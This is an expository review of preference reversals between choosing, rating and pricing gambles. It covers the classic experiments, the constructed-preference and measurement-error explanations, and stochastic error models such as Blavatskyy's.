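# Constructed preferences or measurement error: what discrepancies between choosing, rating and pricing show

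## How choosing, rating and pricing come apart

A preference reversal occurs when a person ranks the same options differently depending on how they are asked. In the best-known case, many people who choose a fairly safe bet over a long shot will put a higher price on the long shot an hour later. Psychologists first reported the pattern in 1971, economists tried for years to eliminate it, and it still appears in new experiments. It matters outside the laboratory because governments and firms often ask people what they value, and do so in different ways. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give the example of public spending, where officials who rank projects by what citizens say they would pay may fund projects that the same citizens would not choose. Developers who train AI models on human judgements face a related problem,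 since some of those judgements are choices between two answers and others are ratings of a single answer.

### Two bets and two kinds of reversal

Researchers call a bet with a high chance of winning a modest sum a P-bet (P for probability) and a bet with a low chance of winning a large sum a $-bet. For example, a P-bet might offer a 0.8 chance of £12 and a $-bet a 0.25 chance of £50, with both paying nothing otherwise. On average, this P-bet pays £9.60 and this $-bet pays £12.50, but a person who dislikes risk can sensibly prefer the P-bet.

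An experimenter can find out which of two bets someone prefers by letting them pick one, or by showing the bets one at a time and asking for either a rating of attractiveness, say from 0 to 80, or a price. These ways of asking are called response modes. The price experimenters usually want is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds as good as the bet. Someone whose certainty equivalent for the P-bet is £8 would choose £8.50 over the bet, but the bet over £7.50. To measure it, experimenters typically tell participants that they own the bet and ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism, which compares the stated price with a random one so that participants do best by stating their true minimum.

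A participant who picks the P-bet but prices it at £8 and the $-bet at £11 shows a standard reversal. Another who picks the $-bet but prices it at £7 and the P-bet at £9 shows a non-standard reversal. If the first participant had asked £14 for the $-bet, the reversal would also have been a strong one, because £14 is more than the P-bet's maximum payoff of £12.

Taken at face value, the prices of £8 and £11 contradict the choice. The $-bet is as good as £11, £11 is better than £8, and £8 is as good as the P-bet, so the $-bet should be better than the P-bet. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, explains that at least one of two assumptions must then be false. The first is transitivity, the rule that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The second is procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same order of preference.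 Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, notes that economists had taken procedure invariance for granted. If it fails, a price of £11 shows how someone answers pricing questions and may be a poor guide to what they would choose.

### The founding experiments

In a 1968 study, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic noticed that people's choices and ratings of gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while their prices depended mainly on the sums to win or lose. They reasoned that it should therefore be possible to build pairs of bets where people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They made this prediction before they observed the effect, which they reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971).

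In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between imaginary bets with roughly equal expected values, did about an hour of other work, and then named a minimum selling price for each bet on its own. The students chose the P-bet about half the time. But 127 (73%) priced the $-bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet, and 144 (83%) never made the opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4 when they chose. The average rating for P-bet choices was 3.10 when the later prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when they agreed with it, so the reversals are hard to attribute to indifference.

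In the second experiment, with results from 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, students gave buying prices, the most they would pay to play each bet. Standard reversals became less common and non-standard ones more common. Lichtenstein and Slovic had expected fewer standard reversals, because people ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers and the effect seemed to come from overpriced $-bets. Selling prices for $-bets in the first experiment had averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices in the second averaged slightly below it. Students reversed more often with selling prices than with buying prices, which is awkward for expected utility theory. The theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because the price paid reduces a buyer's winnings, but none with selling prices.

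The 49 pairs also varied enough to show which features of the bets influenced choices and which influenced prices. Students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss, but 34% of the time when the P-bet did. The losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of students who priced the $-bet higher, but −0.03 with the number who chose the P-bet. This difference may be the most informative result in the paper, because if people based both answers on a single value, without distortion, the same features should matter for both.

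In the third experiment, fourteen male undergraduates came in one at a time and played the bets on a roulette wheel for points that were exchanged for money at the end. They made each choice three times and stated each price three times. They were reminded of their earlier answers before the last round, which was binding. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the P-bet, and another five did so sometimes.

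An experimenter then tried to persuade these eleven participants to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter described a money pump, a series of trades that each look fair to the participant but together lose them money. With the prices used above, the experimenter sells the participant the $-bet for £11, swaps it for the P-bet, which the participant says they prefer, and buys the P-bet back for £8. The experimenter then holds both bets again and has gained £3. The last two participants understood the argument but still refused to change their answers. One student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

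A surviving interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic illustrates how persistent the pattern could be. On all three occasions, a student chose a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over a $-bet. Each time he priced the chosen bet at 400, but he asked 500, then 650, then 550 for the $-bet, making all three strong reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic next ran the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972; published in a journal in 1973). A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 players, seven of them casino dealers, completed 53 games with their own money. The largest loss was $82.75. In favourable pairs, players who had chosen the P-bet priced the $-bet higher in 185 of 229 cases, while those who had chosen the $-bet priced the P-bet higher in only 25 of 255.

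| Experiment | Stakes | Price asked for | P-bet choices that prices contradicted | $-bet choices that prices contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | Imaginary | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | Imaginary | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, third | Real | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | Real | Selling | 81% | 10% |

The casino players also faced unfavourable bets, mirror images of the good ones, in which the $-bet carried a small chance of a large loss. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that the pattern would flip. If people start from the most eye-catching sum and adjust too little, they should offer too much to be rid of a bet with a big loss, even one they would choose over its partner. Players' prices contradicted their choices in 85 of the 112 cases where they had chosen the $-bet as the lesser evil, but in only 46 of the 236 where they had chosen the P-bet.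 The result helps to exclude two other explanations, that players overprice everything or that they set high prices in order to keep gambling, since either habit would have worked against it. However, the analysis left out 182 of 530 pairs of answers, mostly because a player had priced one bet as an asset and the other as a burden.

### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw these findings as a threat to their theory of choice, and in 1979 they published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly.

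The more serious worry was how participants were paid. Most of the earlier gambles were imaginary, and the fourteen students who played for real did not learn how points converted into dollars until the end. They also played every bet, which changed their expected winnings as they went along and might have changed their willingness to take risks. In the new design, as Braga describes it, Grether and Plott paid one group a flat seven dollars and let the other play for real, with a single task drawn at random for payment. They expected fewer reversals when careless answers could cost participants money. In the flat-fee group, prices contradicted 56% of the choices of P-bets. In the group with real incentives, the figure was 70%.

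Grether and Plott ran a second experiment to test whether the word "sell" had made participants haggle instinctively. They asked some participants for the exact sum that would leave them indifferent, without mentioning selling, and reversals were about as frequent as before.

Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the face value of the bets by a hundred in play money and had participants compete for shares of a real pot. They found contradictions in 45% of P-bet choices, compared with 67% in Grether and Plott's data for the same four pairs. Reilly also got a lower rate when he put each participant's starting money on the desk in front of them, though he had changed several other things at once. The rate therefore varies with how the experimenter runs the session, but none of these changes removed the effect.

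### Ratings as a third mode

A chooser compares two bets, while a pricer looks at one and answers in money. Ratings help to separate these two differences, because a person rates one bet at a time but doesn't name a sum. In 1987 Goldstein and Einhorn compared ratings with selling prices. *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals* (Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum, 1992) reports that they found the familiar pattern again, with people rating the likelier bet as more attractive but asking more money for the other. In the running example, a participant might rate the P-bet at 50 and the $-bet at 35 and still want a higher price for the $-bet. Since people gave both of these answers about single bets, looking at bets in isolation can't fully explain the pattern.

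Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum confirmed the discrepancy between ratings and prices with separate groups of about forty students. Some rated a set of 36 gambles, others stated buying prices, and the two groups ranked the gambles differently. In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) then had the same 48 people give ratings, buying prices and selling prices, and also choose between pairs and say how strongly they preferred their choice. In a follow-up, 24 paid participants would actually play the gamble they had given the higher rating or price, so it was in their interest to rank the gambles the same way in every task, but their rankings still differed.

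In Mellers and colleagues' data, judgements about pairs produced an order that differed from both the ratings and the prices. Ratings therefore don't settle whether to believe choices or prices, although the 1968 finding that ratings and choices both rely on probabilities suggests that ratings would agree with choices rather than prices.

### Why the asymmetry needs explaining

Some inconsistency is expected, because people misread questions, change their minds, and may pick either of two bets they find nearly equal. If these were the only causes, the inconsistencies should go both ways. Among people who find the £12 bet and the £50 bet about equally good, some would choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher (a standard reversal), and roughly as many would choose the $-bet but price the P-bet higher (a non-standard reversal). In the first 1971 experiment, 42.5% of all responses were standard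 reversals and 3.1% were non-standard. Braga argues that this asymmetry challenges economic theory, whereas a degree of randomness is compatible with a theory of rational choice. Some economists have reported only the total of all inconsistencies, but a total of 46% could also come from 23% in each direction.

Random slips can produce some asymmetry if they are more common in one task than in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple model of this, in which the P-bet is truly the better one with the same probability *p* in both tasks, and people misreport the true order at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the three experiments, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never exceed 0.25. They concluded that unreliability could not be the sole cause. That is a fair conclusion for this model, but the model assumes that error rates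 are the same for every person and every pair of bets.

The asymmetry between standard and non-standard reversals has persisted. In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) let participants say they were indifferent, which gives people with no real preference a way to avoid reversing. One group also kept a running written record of the bets and their own answers. Standard reversals still made up 19% of that group's responses. Across the study, the rate of non-standard reversals was 5.8% when participants chose before pricing and 9.6% when they priced first.

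An adequate explanation must therefore show why pricing favours the $-bet, or why choosing favours the P-bet. On the constructed view, people form a preference while answering, partly from features of the question, so they give more weight to the bigger prize when asked about money. On the measurement-error view, which *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) develops for gambles, every answer reflects stable values, but the response modes add noise and bias. On the imprecision view, people know their values only to within a range, and the way they are asked affects where in that range their answer falls.

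## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Tversky and Thaler, whom Slovic quotes, compare three theories of value to three baseball umpires. In the first theory, people have values as definite as a body temperature and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias, like the umpire who says "I call them as I see them". In the second, people know their values as directly as the multiplication table, like the umpire who says "I call them as they are". In the third, people form a value only when asked for one, like the umpire who says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". The second theory predicts that the response mode makes no difference, so preference reversals leave measurement error and construction as the main explanations.

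### Preferences formed while answering

Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about gambles, jobs or surgery. He draws on Payne, Bettman and Johnson's idea that people work out such preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". Someone might start from a noticeable number and adjust it, pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, or look for extra considerations that make one option clearly better. The result depends partly on the complexity of the task, the time available and the response mode.

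The response mode could matter because people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, a proposal called scale compatibility. A price is in money, as is the prize, so the prize should affect the price more than the probability does. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing some of the money prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which supports the proposal but suggests that compatibility is not the only cause.

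Choosing may also distort preferences. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed that people give the most prominent attribute extra weight when they choose, because it supplies a reason that is easy to find and defend. They described two road-safety programmes for Israel. One was expected to leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, and the other 570 deaths a year and cost $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of participants picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for saving more lives at the higher cost. If the chance of winning is the prominent attribute of a bet, the same tendency would favour P-bets when people choose.

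How much these findings show depends on what "constructed" means. On a strong reading, no value exists until the question is asked. Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized", because people have many goals and no common measure for them. On a weak reading, people have basic values, such as wanting more money and disliking risk, but these values don't determine how much extra money makes up for how much extra risk, so features of the question influence that tradeoff.

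The strong reading can't be true of every preference, since people prefer £12 to £8 whether or not anyone asks. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift point out in *The Synthesis of Preference* that even the standard demonstrations of construction depend on some existing preferences. For example, adding a decoy that is worse than one of two options draws people towards that option only if they already recognise the decoy as worse. Bettman, Luce and Payne, who favour construction, wrote in 1998 that people have firm preferences about some things. The strong reading is more plausible as a claim about particular trade-offs, such as a 0.8 chance of £12 against a 0.25 chance of £50.

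An equation that Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993, and that Kivetz and colleagues discuss, captures the weak reading:

*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θg*(*x*, *S*)

Here *v*(*x*) is the value that option *x* has in any context, *g*(*x*, *S*) is what the set of available options *S* adds to or subtracts from that value, and *θ* is the weight of the context. The equation can also describe reversals if *S* stands for the response mode. With *θ* = 0, a person would reverse their preference only by accident. On the strong reading, *v*(*x*) does not exist.

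The difference matters in practice to anyone who asks people what they value. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic advised designers of environmental surveys to work as architects, who help people build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one. Simon et al. (2007) repeat the contrast and add that people change their preferences even while they are deciding.

### Stable preferences that people discover

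Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to eliminate reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which allows for them, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He contrasts psychologists' interest in thought processes with economists' interest in how people behave in markets and committees. As Sugden (2024) explains the hypothesis in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but their decisions don't necessarily reveal them. Various biases can affect people who face an unfamiliar task, and they make considered choices that reflect their stable preferences only when they have enough experience and enough at stake.

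Under this hypothesis, reversals would be a great threat to economics if they occurred among experienced traders, but not if they were limited to students who had never priced a bet before. Plott had already accepted in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can refute the theory of rational choice. He argued that economists keep the theory because no alternative accomplishes as much.

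Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott was treating rational behaviour as if it needed no explanation. He compared this to a psychology of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, so the error helps show how they judge distances in general. Similarly, people may use a bet's top prize to judge its worth. The top prize is a reasonable clue, and someone who relies on it could price most bets sensibly and still ask too much for $-bets.

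Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for Plott's hypothesis mixed. The evidence is also hard to interpret, because people can settle into a pattern of choices without having discovered what they like. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 people play an online game in which they spent a budget on fictional fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value in points, but participants saw only a rough guess of it until they bought one. Participants contradicted their earlier choices mainly in the early rounds, but some never tried fruits that were better than the guesses suggested. People found out that a guess was too high when they bought the fruit, but a guess that was too low often put them off buying, so they didn't learn the fruit's true value.

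*Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* (Simonson, 2008) makes a more modest case for stable values. Simonson accepts that construction often plays an important role, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging amounts and trade-offs in isolation, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. He thinks their answers still have inherent preferences behind them, which are stable dispositions that a person has before anyone tests them. Such a preference can lie dormant until the person encounters the right object, as Simonson thinks his own liking for a particular pillow did.

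Plott's hypothesis requires people to have a coherent set of preferences, whereas Simonson's requires only stable dispositions. Kivetz and colleagues give the example of a child with a disposition towards sweet foods who prefers chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. Similarly, someone could have a stable taste for safety without having a ready price for a 0.8 chance of £12. Simonson's view is close to the weak reading of construction. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction and that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear. Kivetz and colleagues, who largely agree with Simonson, concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a given choice came from an inherent preference or from something in the surroundings.

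### When different instruments must agree

Slovic compares choosing to a pan balance, and pricing or rating to a sliding scale. The two devices always agree on which of two objects is heavier. On the measurement view, choosing, pricing and rating all measure the same quantity, so the question is what kind of fault could make them disagree.

Economists usually model inconsistent choices by adding random components to a true preference. *Does choice change preferences* points out that this approach assumes stable preferences, an assumption that researchers rarely discuss. Extended to several response modes, the model is:

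answer to option *x* in mode *m* = *f*ₘ(*v*(*x*)) + noise

The latent value *v*(*x*) is the same in every mode, and *f*ₘ converts it into pounds, rating points or whatever the mode requires. Each mode can have its own *f*. For example, a seller might ask a third more than each bet is worth, and a rater might squeeze all the good bets into the top of the scale. If every *f* is strictly increasing, a better option would always get a higher answer in the absence of noise. If the noise also has a median of zero, a person's median answers must rank the options in the same order in every mode.

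Suppose the P-bet has the higher latent value, so *v*(P) > *v*($). Since *f*ₘ is strictly increasing, *f*ₘ(*v*(P)) > *f*ₘ(*v*($)). Noise with a median of zero leaves the median answer to each bet *x* at *f*ₘ(*v*(*x*)), so the median answer is higher for the P-bet. This holds for any mode, any strictly increasing *f*ₘ and any amount of noise.

In a choice between the two bets, the person takes the P-bet whenever *f*(*v*(P)) − *f*(*v*($)) + noise is above zero. Since *f*(*v*(P)) is greater than *f*(*v*($)), this happens whenever the noise is zero or more. The noise is zero or more at least half the time, so the person takes the P-bet at least half the time.

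Now suppose that someone faces the same choice many times and takes the P-bet in most of them, but their median price is higher for the $-bet. Under these assumptions, no single latent value could produce both results. Asking too much for everything wouldn't explain this, because it leaves the order unchanged. If the value is stable and better bets don't get lower prices, there must be a bias that depends on some feature of the bets besides their value. For example, suppose the P-bet is worth £6.80 to this person and the $-bet £6, and they add a tenth of each bet's top prize to its price. They would ask £8 for the P-bet (£6.80 + £1.20) and £11 for the $-bet (£6 + £5), the prices in the standard reversal described earlier.

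Goldstein and Einhorn attributed reversals between ratings and prices to the way people map a bet's subjective value onto the response scale. Slovic objects that their model can accommodate reversals but does not predict the variety of compatibility effects found in experiments.

The result is about medians and may not hold for averages. If someone prices the $-bet at £5, £6, £6, £7 and £31 on five occasions, the median is £6 but the average is £11. Occasional high prices could therefore give the $-bet a higher average price than a P-bet that the same person always prices at £6.80.

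It also concerns one person's repeated answers. Suppose that three people value the P-bet at £5, £9 and £6, and the $-bet at £4, £8 and £20. Two of the three will choose the P-bet, but the group's median price is higher for the $-bet (£8 against £6), even though each person is consistent. A reversal between a majority's choice and a group's median price therefore does not establish a bias.

A measurement model that includes a bias tied to features looks much like the weak reading of construction. The remaining disagreement is whether a complete *v*(*x*) can be recovered once the bias is removed, and it is not obvious that any data could settle this.

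### Predictions for the evidence to test

The table separates stable values with only noise from stable values with both noise and bias, because their predictions often differ. The last column describes the strong reading of construction. The weak reading's predictions are closer to those for stable values when a person's basic values nearly determine the answer.

| Evidence | Stable values, noise only | Stable values, bias tied to features | Construction |
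|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | Median answers agree across modes | Modes still disagree | Modes still disagree, and answers move when cues change |
| Better incentives | Less scatter, so fewer reversals of both kinds | Fewer standard reversals, if effort reduces the bias | No general reason for modes to converge |
| Practice with feedback | Less scatter around the same values | Answers approach the person's own values | Answers approach prices or other cues met in practice |
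| Correlations between modes | As high as the noise allows | Lower, until a correction for features restores them | Lower, with no correction that works generally |

Repeating a question mainly tests for noise. A person who constructs a price the same way each time will give steady answers, so steady answers within one mode don't show that the value existed beforehand. Noise alone can hardly explain the student in 1971 who made a strong reversal on all three occasions, but either a bias or a constructed preference could.

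Higher stakes should reduce the noise that carelessness adds, and Plott's hypothesis implies that they should also help people overcome bias. If people construct their preferences, higher stakes might only make them do so more carefully, still starting from the prize when pricing and from the odds when choosing. Grether and Plott found that reversals were no rarer with real money, which counts against carelessness as the main cause, but the stakes were modest and participants had little chance to learn.

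The effects of practice should distinguish the views more clearly. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* draws from Plott the prediction that people should become more sensitive to probabilities when they face similar decisions repeatedly, see the consequences and have good reason to reflect. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) work out how a market might teach people to state their values, and suggest that people correct the errors that leave them worse off.

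In some auctions, the person who asks least sells their bet at the second-lowest asking price. Someone who values the $-bet at £6 but asks £11 misses a gain of £2 if the market price is £8, so they have a reason to ask for less next time. If the market price is £5, they lose nothing by asking too much and may never change their ask. An explanation based on such stable values therefore predicts that anomalies will eventually disappear from market prices but only become less common in individual asks.

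Fewer reversals after practice would not be enough to confirm Plott's hypothesis, though. People who are unsure of a bet's value may take the last market price as a hint, which Loomes and colleagues call a shaping effect. When the second-lowest ask sets the price in an auction with more than three sellers, that price is below the median ask, so shaping lowers asks. It probably lowers them most for $-bets, whose large prizes make a wide range of prices seem reasonable. Reversals would then become rarer without anyone having discovered a preference. A better test is whether people's final prices depend on the market in which they practised.

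If each *f* is a straight line and the noise in different answers is independent, the measurement model predicts that the correlation between two modes should equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A mode's reliability is the correlation between its answers on two occasions. If prices have a reliability of 0.81 and ratings 0.64, prices and ratings should correlate at 0.72. A bias towards large prizes would push the correlation below this figure, because the bias recurs whenever people state prices but doesn't affect their ratings in the same way.

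A positive correlation between response modes is not enough to refute construction, since nearly everyone prefers better odds and bigger prizes however they are asked. Stronger evidence against construction would be that people who price a particular bet unusually high, compared with their other prices and with other people's, also rate it unusually high. This pattern is expected if people have stable personal values, but the strong version of construction gives little reason to expect it.

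In a 2015 email exchange with Sugden, Kahneman suggested, as a further test, showing people their conflicting answers and seeing whether they regard one as more truly their own. He had noticed informally that they do for some questions. People who said they would not replace a lost theatre ticket often changed their minds after considering the loss of the same sum in cash, while those who considered the cash first kept their answer. But when people gave conflicting answers about a policy described in terms of lives saved or lives lost, neither seemed more genuine to them. Sugden doubts that such judgements are themselves independent of context. The same doubt applies to the nine participants in 1971 who changed their answers under questioning, because the experimenter's persuasion could have created a preference as easily as uncovered one.

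## Models of random error around stable values

The simplest version of the measurement view assumes no bias. It holds that everyone has a settled preference between the two bets, and that reversals occur because people make random errors when they choose or price. The way a model incorporates these errors determines how asymmetric the pattern of reversals can be.

### Two error rates

In the error model that Lichtenstein and Slovic tested in 1971, *p* is the share of people who truly prefer the P-bet. Call the error rate *q* for choices and *r* for price orderings, and let the two kinds of error be independent. Someone who makes both errors gives consistent answers, so a reversal takes exactly one. A standard reversal comes either from a person who prefers the P-bet, chooses it and misorders the prices, or from a person who prefers the $-bet, chooses the P-bet by mistake and orders the prices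 correctly:

standard = *p*(1 − *q*)*r* + (1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *r*)

non-standard = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*r* + *pq*(1 − *r*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (2*p* − 1)[(1 − *q*)*r* − *q*(1 − *r*)], which simplifies to:

standard − non-standard = (2*p* − 1)(*r* − *q*)

The two kinds of reversal are equally common only if people's preferences split evenly or the two tasks are equally error-prone. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the P-bet, 10% of choices are wrong and 40% of price orderings are wrong. Then 30% of people make a standard reversal and 12% a non-standard one, although nobody has a bias. Standard reversals can also outnumber non-standard ones when most people prefer the $-bet, if people make more errors in choosing than in pricing.

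The model has a limit, however. If *q* is below one half, most people choose the P-bet only if most people prefer it, because the share who choose it exceeds one half by (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*q*). Those who choose it correctly, *p*(1 − *q*), then outnumber those who choose it by mistake, (1 − *p*)*q*. Call the correct choosers' share of all P-bet choosers *t*, which is therefore above one half. The proportion of P-bet choosers who reverse is:

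*tr* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *r*) = ½ − (2*t* − 1)(½ − *r*)

If *r* is also below one half, this is always less than one half. In the numerical case, 74% choose the P-bet and 41% of them reverse. The limit still holds when choices split evenly. They roughly did in the first 1971 experiment, but prices contradicted 83% of P-bet choices. Total reversals equal ½ − ½(1 − 2*q*)(1 − 2*r*), so they also stay below one half whatever people prefer.

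Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the model after finding that no real value of *p* fitted their data exactly. But Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, points out that they tested only *p* = 0.5, as an approximation, and at that value the model predicts no asymmetry whatever the error rates. He looked for the best-fitting values instead. For the first experiment, these were *p* = 0.12, *q* = 0.46 and *r* = 0, which would mean, implausibly, that 88% of students preferred the $-bet, chose almost at random and never misordered their prices. Even with the best-fitting values, the model fitted the data from all three experiments too poorly to be accepted.

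### Incentives and noisy maximisation

In *Preference Reversals* (2010), the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Thomas Rietz argue that incentives to state true values matter more than Grether and Plott thought, because answers given under such incentives look like noisy maximisation. In this model, people try to act on stable preferences but make errors, at a different rate in each task.

In Grether and Plott's group with real incentives, according to Braga, 26.4% of all answers were standard reversals and 8.4% non-standard, while 9.9% consistently favoured the P-bet and 55.3% the $-bet. The two-error model reproduces all four figures if *p* is about 0.12, *q* 0.32 and *r* 0.08. In the flat-fee group, 29.0% were standard reversals and 5.7% non-standard, and the model could fit the data exactly only with a negative error rate in pricing.

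These figures also complicate Grether and Plott's surprising result. The share of P-bet choices that prices contradicted rose from 56% to 70% when money was at stake, but participants also chose the P-bet less often (36% of the time rather than 49%). As a share of all answers, standard reversals exceeded non-standard ones by 18 percentage points with money at stake, down from 23 without it. Braga argues that without an agreed account of where the errors occur, it is hard to say whether the effect became stronger or weaker.

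The incentives were weak. Under the BDM mechanism, a seller who overprices a bet loses money only when the random offer falls between the bet's true value to them and the stated price. If offers range evenly from £0 to £50, a person who values the $-bet at £6 and asks £11 loses 25p on average. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in Reilly's experiment cost participants an average of 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision was certain to count. He concluded that participants had little reason to think harder.

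Braga suspects that Harrison underestimated the loss by assuming that the $-bet was worth just under the price of the P-bet. If it was worth much less, the true loss could easily be four times as large. Harrison also doubled the cost of each pricing error by halving the range of offers, but reversals remained about as common. People may not notice such costs, in which case raising them won't make answers more accurate.

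The exact fit to Grether and Plott's data is weak evidence for noisy maximisation, because the model has three free parameters and the data have only three independent shares. The fitted values are also hard to believe, since they imply that most people who chose the P-bet did so by mistake. If errors were independent, only about 0.4% of people would choose it nine times out of nine. *Preference Uncertainty* (Shi, 2025) reports an experiment in which 175 people faced the same choice nine times among other tasks, and 54 of them (31%) took the P-bet every time. The participants and bets were different, and some people may have remembered their earlier answers, but the gap is very large. Only 31% of these 54 valued the P-bet above the $-bet, so if their choices showed what they preferred, most of their price orderings were wrong.

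### How errors in pricing could favour the $-bet

Careless pricing could produce an error rate above one half. Suppose that someone who stops paying attention is equally likely to name any price between zero and the top prize. If they do this for both a £12 P-bet and a £50 $-bet, they will price the $-bet higher 88% of the time. Braga uses this kind of calculation to show that a single error rate *r* is unrealistic, because lapses mostly cause errors among people who prefer the P-bet.

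Occasional lapses in pricing have a similar effect. A person who values the P-bet at £6.80 and the $-bet at £6, but names a random price one time in five, will misorder the two bets about 25% of the time. If the values were swapped, they would misorder them only 9% of the time. Stable values and unbiased inattention can therefore produce an excess of standard reversals. Braga doubts that such lapses are common, and expects most pricing errors to be small and to fall on both sides of the true value.

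Preferences may also vary without anyone making an error. In a theory that Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1995, each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for every decision. Choosing between two bets takes one draw, but pricing them takes two, one for each bet. Suppose someone is equally likely to be in a cautious mood, in which the P-bet is worth £1 and the $-bet £2, or in a bold mood, in which they are worth £3 and £4. This person always chooses the $-bet. But a quarter of the time they will price the P-bet in the bold mood and the $-bet in the cautious one, and so put a higher price on the P-bet.

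Braga calculated how large the excess of standard over non-standard reversals can be if every ordering obeys expected utility theory. If a person chooses the P-bet with probability *g* and prices it higher with probability *h*, the excess is *g* − *h*, and *h* can be as low as *g*²/2. Someone who chooses the P-bet half the time could therefore price it higher only one time in eight. They would then make standard reversals 44% of the time and non-standard ones 6%, close to the 42.5% and 3.1% in the first 1971 experiment.

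This person would be very odd, though. Half the time they would regard the P-bet as worthless and the $-bet as worth at least the P-bet's top prize. The rest of the time, their value for the P-bet would be spread evenly from almost nothing to its top prize, and they would always value the $-bet slightly less than the P-bet. When Braga instead let people's attitudes to risk vary around a typical level, using bets like those in the best-known experiments, *g* and *h* differed by less than 10 percentage points for any *g* below 0.75. Explaining the 1971 data requires a difference of 39 points.

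### Noise that looks like intransitivity

Random variation can also make transitive preferences look intransitive. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine a person who, when offered two bets, chooses each half the time. The two bets also have the same choice-derived value, which is the sure sum at which the person takes the bet in half of repeated choices. The bets differ only in that, as the sure sum rises, the person's choices between it and the $-bet change more gradually than those between it and the other bet.

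This person now chooses between each bet and a sure sum somewhat above that value. They take the $-bet with probability 0.27, but the P-bet with probability only 0.07. The cycle that matches a standard reversal is choosing the $-bet over the sum, the sum over the P-bet and the P-bet over the $-bet. Its probability is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.126. The opposite cycle has a probability of 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 0.026.

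Among a hundred such people, an experimenter would expect 12 or 13 cycles in one direction and two or three in the other. A standard test would reject the hypothesis that both directions are equally likely, even though everyone's underlying preferences are transitive. If the curves are symmetrical, a sure sum equally far below the bets' value would reverse the pattern. An experimenter therefore can't distinguish noise from intransitivity with a single sum, but can vary the sum to find the point at which people choose each bet over it half the time. Loomes and Pogrebna designed their own experiments around that idea.

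### Blavatskyy's model

Pavlo Blavatskyy, an economist, published a model in 2009 that derives both choices and prices from a single source of noise. It has no separate error rates. A person chooses bet A over bet B with probability:

Pr(A over B) = *φ*(*a*) / [*φ*(*a*) + *φ*(*b*)]

Here *a* is the expected utility of A minus that of a common minimum, and *b* is the same difference for B. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a bet's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The common minimum is the best bet that offers no greater chance than either A or B of winning at least any given sum. For a 0.8 chance of £12 and a 0.25 chance of £50, the common minimum is a 0.25 chance of £12.

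The function *φ* never decreases and equals zero at zero, so a person never chooses a bet that is worse than the other at every level. Researchers often use *φ*(*z*) = *z*^*α*. When *α* is zero, the person chooses at random, and as *α* grows, they choose the bet with the higher expected utility more reliably.

A person pricing a bet behaves as if choosing between the bet and every possible sure sum. The stated price is a random draw from a distribution in which the probability of a price of *x* or less equals the probability of choosing a sure *x* over the bet.

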